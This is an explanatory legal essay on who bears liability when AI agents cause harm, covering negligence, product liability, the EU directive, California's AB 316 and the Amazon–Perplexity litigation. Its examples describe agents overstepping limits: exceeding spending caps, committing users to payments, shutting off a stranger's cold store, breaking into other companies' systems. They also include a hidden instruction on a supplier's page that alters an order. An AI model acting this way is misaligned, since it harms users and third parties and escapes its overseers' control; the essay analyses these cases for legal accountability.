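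A victim can't sue the agent, because software isn't a legal person and owns nothing. The victim has to connect the harm to a person or a company, and US law has three main ways to do that. Negligence makes people liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong, as employers are for their employees' wrongs. Product liability makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective product, in some cases even if the manufacturer was careful.

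The type of loss can rule out a claim regardless of fault. Under the economic loss rule, US courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law and don't allow negligence or product liability claims for them. The 360 extra filters caused no injury or property damage, so the firm's claim against the agent's developer would rest mainly on their contract.

### Proving negligence

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable injury. One way to judge a breach is the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge. As Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, explains, it finds a defendant liable only if prevention would have cost less than the expected harm. With B for the cost of the precaution, P for the probability of harm and L for the size of the loss,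 failing to take the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Suppose having the gateway check orders against the cap would have cost Ana's firm €300 a year. If the chance of an €18,000 over-order was 5% a year, the expected loss was €900, so leaving the check off was careless. Nobody would have such exact figures in a real case, but a log of earlier near misses would help estimate the probability.

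This finding would count against the firm even when the firm is the claimant. Under comparative fault, a court reduces the damages by the claimant's share of the blame, so the entry "cap check: not configured" would help the developer's defence.

### The possible defendants

| Defendant | What the claimant must show | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| User | A careless instruction, or approval of an action the user should have refused | The instruction and the exact text of any approval |
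| Deployer | Excessive access for the agent, or a missing check that a careful organisation would have had | Permissions, caps, waivers and earlier alerts |
| Developer | A defect in the agent program, or a missing safeguard or warning | The program version, the proposed call beside the call sent, and test results |
| Model provider | A defect in the model itself, and a causal link from it to the harm | The model version and its full input and output |
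| API operator | Carelessness in accepting the call, or in letting harmful instructions onto its pages | Its own call log and a saved copy of the page |

Ana's instruction to order 40 filters was reasonable, so a negligence claim against her would probably fail. Even if she had carelessly approved 400, a claimant would normally sue the firm, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence in the course of their work.

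Private users have no employer to bear the loss. Yao cites a New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

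Vicarious liability doesn't fit a deployer and its software well, since the doctrine requires an employee who has committed a wrong. A tribunal can avoid the problem by treating the software's output as the company's own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Moffatt's screenshot of the chat proved what the chatbot had told him.

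People often cite the Air Canada case for rejecting the argument that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions. The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect making that argument, and called it "a remarkable submission". The decision was final, but it came from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings don't bind other courts. It also concerned false information on a company's own website, so it only indirectly supports holding a deployer liable when its agent acts on someone else's system.

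*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the liability of the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools rejected his applications to more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, because they had delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting candidates. Mobley received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which made it plausible that software had made the decision. In May 2025 the judge preliminarily allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

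The first ruling decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim, and the second only that applicants could pursue the age claim together at that stage. Neither found that Workday had discriminated. The agency theory also depends on the wording of US discrimination statutes, so it doesn't make every developer liable for what its customers' agents do. But customers' involvement may not shield a developer that makes decisions for them.

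A claim against the model provider is harder. The provider didn't choose the tools, the cap or the supplier, and the developer may have altered what the model received. In US product law, the maker of a sound component isn't normally liable when somebody builds it into a dangerous product, unless the maker took a substantial part in the integration. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, considers the remaining gaps in liability most serious for the companies that develop models.

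The API operator is the easiest of these defendants to overlook. If the filter supplier let a stranger put a hidden instruction on its catalogue page, Ana's firm could argue that the supplier had failed to secure the page. The firm would also have to prove that the instruction changed the order.

### Product liability and the new EU directive

US product law distinguishes design defects, which affect every copy of a product, from manufacturing defects, in which one item departs from the design. A manufacturer is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, even if it was careful. For a design defect, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Herbosch notes that harmful AI outputs mostly fall in the design category because they come from training. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn users about risks. Whether software is a product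 is still unsettled in the United States, although a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot app proceed in May 2025.

EU Directive 2024/2853 expressly makes software a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so two copies of the same agent could fall under different rules.

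Suppose Ben lets an agent manage his heating. It turns the boiler off during a frost, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins his living room. He has to prove that the agent was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within what is necessary and proportionate. The court must then presume that the agent was defective if:

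- the developer fails to disclose that evidence
- Ben shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

Any one of these is enough, and the developer can rebut the presumption. The court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and Ben shows they are likely. This provision matters most if the developer kept few logs, because a court can order disclosure only of evidence at a defendant's disposal, and a developer that never recorded the call may have nothing to withhold. The directive's recitals partly address this by treating the lack of a legally required logging function as a breach of a safety requirement. But the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems haven't started to apply and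 may never cover Ben's heating agent.

Ana's firm couldn't claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. The directive doesn't cover pure economic loss, so Ben couldn't use it to recover the price of shoes his agent bought against his instructions. He would have to rely on contract, payment law or national negligence law.

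Where the directive applies, the maker of a defective component, which could include a model provider, can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. If several companies are liable for the same damage, Ben can claim the full amount from any of them, and none can use a contract to exclude its liability to him. A developer may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can limit that defence. Courts have yet to consider how this defence applies to a model whose errors are common but individually unpredictable.

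### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, civil defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still present other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability, and the fault of another person or company.

In the filter case, the developer couldn't avoid liability by saying that the model chose 400 on its own. The developer could still argue that the program had passed the model a catalogue page with a hidden instruction, that nobody could have foreseen the attack, or that the firm should have turned on the cap check. These arguments are about what people did or could have known, and the parties would need the log to settle them.

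The line is less clear for foreseeability, because a developer might argue that nobody could have predicted a particular output, which comes close to saying that the AI acted by itself. A judge will have to decide how specifically a defendant must have foreseen the harm. Almost every developer should foresee that an agent may order the wrong quantity, but none could foresee that a particular model will add a zero to a particular order.

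During its passage, the industry group TechNet warned that the bill risked imposing strict liability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, answered that the bill didn't change the basis for liability and only removed a theoretical defence that no one appeared to have used in California. On that reading, a claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong.

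### When an agent enters a system without permission

Computer-misuse laws usually depend on a person's intent. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers intentional access to a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. To sue under it, a private claimant must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies only if a person intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised.

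Someone who tells an agent to break into a competitor's server intends the break-in, and the agent is only the means. Intent is much harder to prove against someone who sets a lawful task and learns afterwards that the agent broke in to complete it. In the security tests that Anthropic reviewed in July, its staff had intended the models to attack fictional targets. On those facts, the companies whose systems the models entered would probably do better with a negligence claim over the open internet connection than with one that requires proof of intent.

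Intent can also develop during an incident. If staff receive an alert that their agent is inside another company's system and let it continue, they can no longer say they didn't know. The most important records in the case would then be those showing when the alert arrived, who read it and what they did next.

A different problem arises when a customer lets an agent use their account and the platform objects. The leading example is Amazon's case against Perplexity. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the March injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the customer's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, while the customer's browser exchanges data with Amazon.

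The court therefore held that the customer, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and they limited their ruling to the facts of the case. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law.

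The ruling decided only who had accessed Amazon's computers, not whether a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court had found a company liable for continuing to use Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that the court in *Power Ventures* had assumed that the company itself accessed Facebook, and that the new decision depends on how Comet works. A court might rule differently on an agent that contacts a platform directly from its developer's servers.

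That matters for Ana's purchasing agent, which calls the supplier's API from a server. If the supplier withdrew its permission and the firm kept sending orders, the firm couldn't rely on the Perplexity ruling to argue that somebody else had accessed the system. The same would be true of the developer if it hosted the agent.

Platforms can also use contracts to control access, and the court noted that Amazon could still do so through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves the customers, whom Amazon might now try to sue. Ropes & Gray describe an earlier case in which LinkedIn failed to stop the data-scraping company hiQ under the CFAA. But a court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

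On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that activity on Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Because the August ruling depended on which computers contacted Amazon, server logs could matter more than any argument about the nature of agents.

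Amazon also blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta, and told customers that Muse's access breached the conditions they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had earlier said that Muse can't see passwords. For now, a customer's permission may protect the maker of a locally run assistant from a hacking claim in the western states, but it doesn't prevent a site from blocking the assistant.

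### Using the log to divide fault

Yao proposes deciding who is at fault by finding the point in the log where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. A court would ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Did the user set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared scope and permissions?
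4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary, such as a large payment, without confirmation?

If the step served the user's goal by unauthorised means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor sets the result but not the method, and generally isn't liable for the contractor's wrongs. Liability would then tend to shift to the developer or deployer that failed to limit the agent's powers enough. If the agent replaced the user's goal with another, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", who has abandoned the employer's business for their own. The user would no longer be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a design defect.

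The filter order belongs to the first type. Ordering filters served the goal Ana had set. The agent's token allowed it to place orders, but this one exceeded the firm's cap, and the agent spent €20,000 without asking anyone. Yao's method therefore clears Ana. It helps less in choosing between the firm, which left the cap check off, and the developer, which may have supplied the gateway without a working default. The method gives reasons for assigning fault but does not set each party's percentage.

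The comparison with contractors is also imperfect because a human contractor can be sued and may carry insurance, so a victim has someone to claim from when the client escapes liability. With an agent, the victim depends on the developer or deployer being held liable instead. Yao wants courts to do this, but none has adopted the scheme, and Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested it against decided cases.

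Yao's proposal is more immediately useful on missing logs. It would let courts infer that missing or selective records were unfavourable to whoever controlled the logging, or make that party disprove fault. This goes further than the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, which doesn't cover a company that never recorded the information. At present, a developer with poor logs can be harder to sue than one with good logs, and the proposal would remove that perverse advantage. Courts would need to limit the inference to records that a reasonable developer would have kept, or every gap would count as fault.

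### Refine the law or rewrite it?

Herbosch argues that today's agents resemble ordinary products and that tort law needs only targeted changes. Developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, because they choose the training data and safeguards, so they should carry most of the liability. Users should carry more when they understand a risk and take it anyway, such as when a doctor treats a patient solely on a chatbot's advice. He also warns against making liability too easy to establish, because early systems may bring society benefits that their makers can't charge for.

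One of Herbosch's two main proposals would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, making developers strictly liable for it. The other borrows the idea of "loss of chance" from medical malpractice. When a doctor fails to treat a patient who might not have recovered anyway, some courts award the full loss multiplied by the probability that the failure caused it. Under the same rule, if a missing safeguard had a 60% chance of preventing a €10,000 loss, the victim would receive €6,000. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), the longer article behind the argument, Herbosch limits his case to existing and foreseeable systems and accepts that more fundamental reform may become necessary if AI advances quickly.

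Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, thinks rules designed for a single system with a known developer are already inadequate for agents. One company's agent can now choose another company's agent while a job is running, and that agent can call a third. Product law assumes that an assembler selected the components, but no person selected these agents. Rules for joint wrongdoers could divide the blame, but only if somebody recorded what passed between the agents.

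The filter order doesn't favour either side. The firm has a contract with the developer and lost only money, so reclassifying training data wouldn't overcome the economic loss rule. There is also no chain of companies to sort through. A better contract and a working cap would have helped more than either reform.

Liability is harder to assign when a chain of agents damages a stranger's property. Suppose Ana's firm asks company X's maintenance agent to have new filters fitted. X's agent asks company Y's scheduling agent to switch the ventilation off for two hours on Sunday. Y's agent passes the job to company Z's building-control agent but omits the finishing time. Without asking anyone, Z's agent also turns off a bakery's cold store on the same circuit. The bakery, which has no contract with any of the four firms, loses €10,000 of stock to spoilage.

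With a log of each hand-over, a court might divide the fault like this. The percentages are invented:

| Party | Fault shown by the records | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's firm | It approved the job without checking which systems would be affected | 10% | €1,000 |
| X | Its agent never confirmed that the ventilation was back on | 20% | €2,000 |
| Y | Its agent dropped the finishing time | 40% | €4,000 |
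| Z | Its agent turned off the cold store without confirmation | 30% | €3,000 |

If Y is bankrupt, the result depends on the local rule. Under proportional liability, each party pays only its own share, and the bakery recovers €6,000. Under joint and several liability, the bakery can collect the full €10,000 from X, which must then seek contributions from the others and may never recover Y's €4,000. Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose between these rules, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise.

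This example supports Herbosch to the extent that courts already know how to divide a loss among several careless parties. His argument would be harder to defend if the hand-over logs were missing. The bakery could show that Z's agent cut the power, but Z would blame its instructions, and X and Y would each blame the other. Loss of chance deals with doubt about whether a precaution would have worked, not about which company failed to take it. A California case, *Summers v. Tice* (1948), required each of two careless hunters to prove that he had not shot the claimant. To rely on that case, the bakery would first have to show that each company had been careless.

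Srinivasan's case for mandatory logs at each hand-over, with a verifiable identity for each agent, is therefore stronger than the case for a new theory of fault. Her criticism of AB 316 is less convincing. She objects that it doesn't specify which of three companies loses the defence that the AI acted by itself. On its wording, all three lose it if each developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused the harm. But AB 316 doesn't provide a way to divide the damages, and each company can still blame the others.

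### Contracts, indemnities and insurance

The parties can settle much of this by contract before any harm occurs. Suppose the developer's contract with Ana's firm caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, €3,600. If the developer is wholly to blame for €18,000 of unwanted filters, the firm still bears €14,400 of the loss. A contract may also exclude liability for wrong outputs altogether, or make the customer responsible for checking the outputs.

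An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss. The developer might promise to pay if a third party sues the firm over a fault in the agent, but exclude claims arising from how the firm configured it. The parties would then argue about whether the missing cap check was a fault in the program or a configuration choice, so the contract should state who sets the limits, who tests them and who keeps the logs. It should also give the firm a right to the developer's records after an incident, and require the developer to obtain the model provider's records too.

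These terms don't bind outsiders, so the bakery could sue any of the four companies for its full claim against that company, whatever caps they had agreed among themselves. A cap would matter only when the company that paid tried to recover from the others. An indemnity also covers only as much as the company that gave it can pay.

Insurance has similar limits. A general liability policy typically covers injury and property damage to others, which would include the bakery's stock but not the firm's own bill for filters. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. A firm whose policy includes such a clause could be uninsured for the bakery's claim. Other insurers have begun selling policies specifically for AI liability. Yao suggests that insurers could use interaction logs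 to set prices, charging less for agents with confirmation steps.

Before letting an agent act, a firm should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers the agent's actions, including those nobody approved, and which records the insurer would want with a claim. A policy might cover an employee's mistake but exclude one by software, so the firm and the insurer could end up arguing about whether an employee or the agent caused the harm.

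### Naming a responsible person

None of these rules requires Ana's firm to know which employee is responsible for the purchasing agent, but the firm will need that name when something goes wrong. OpenAI was slow to connect its own models to the break-in at Hugging Face, partly because different staff knew about different warning signs. A firm with ten agents and no assigned owners could easily have the same problem on a smaller scale.

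Before an agent goes live, the firm should name one person to oversee it, and a deputy. That person approves the agent's permissions and spending cap, receives its alerts, and decides when to suspend it. They also need to know which outside companies' agents it may call.

Naming someone doesn't transfer the firm's liability to them. The supplier and the bakery would still claim against the firm, and a manager who did the job reasonably shouldn't be blamed for a model's mistake. The appointment is fair only if the manager has the authority to turn the agent off and enough time to read its records. An employee who receives 500 alerts a day and can't revoke the agent's token is responsible in name only, and a claimant's lawyer could use the arrangement as evidence that the firm supervised the agent carelessly.
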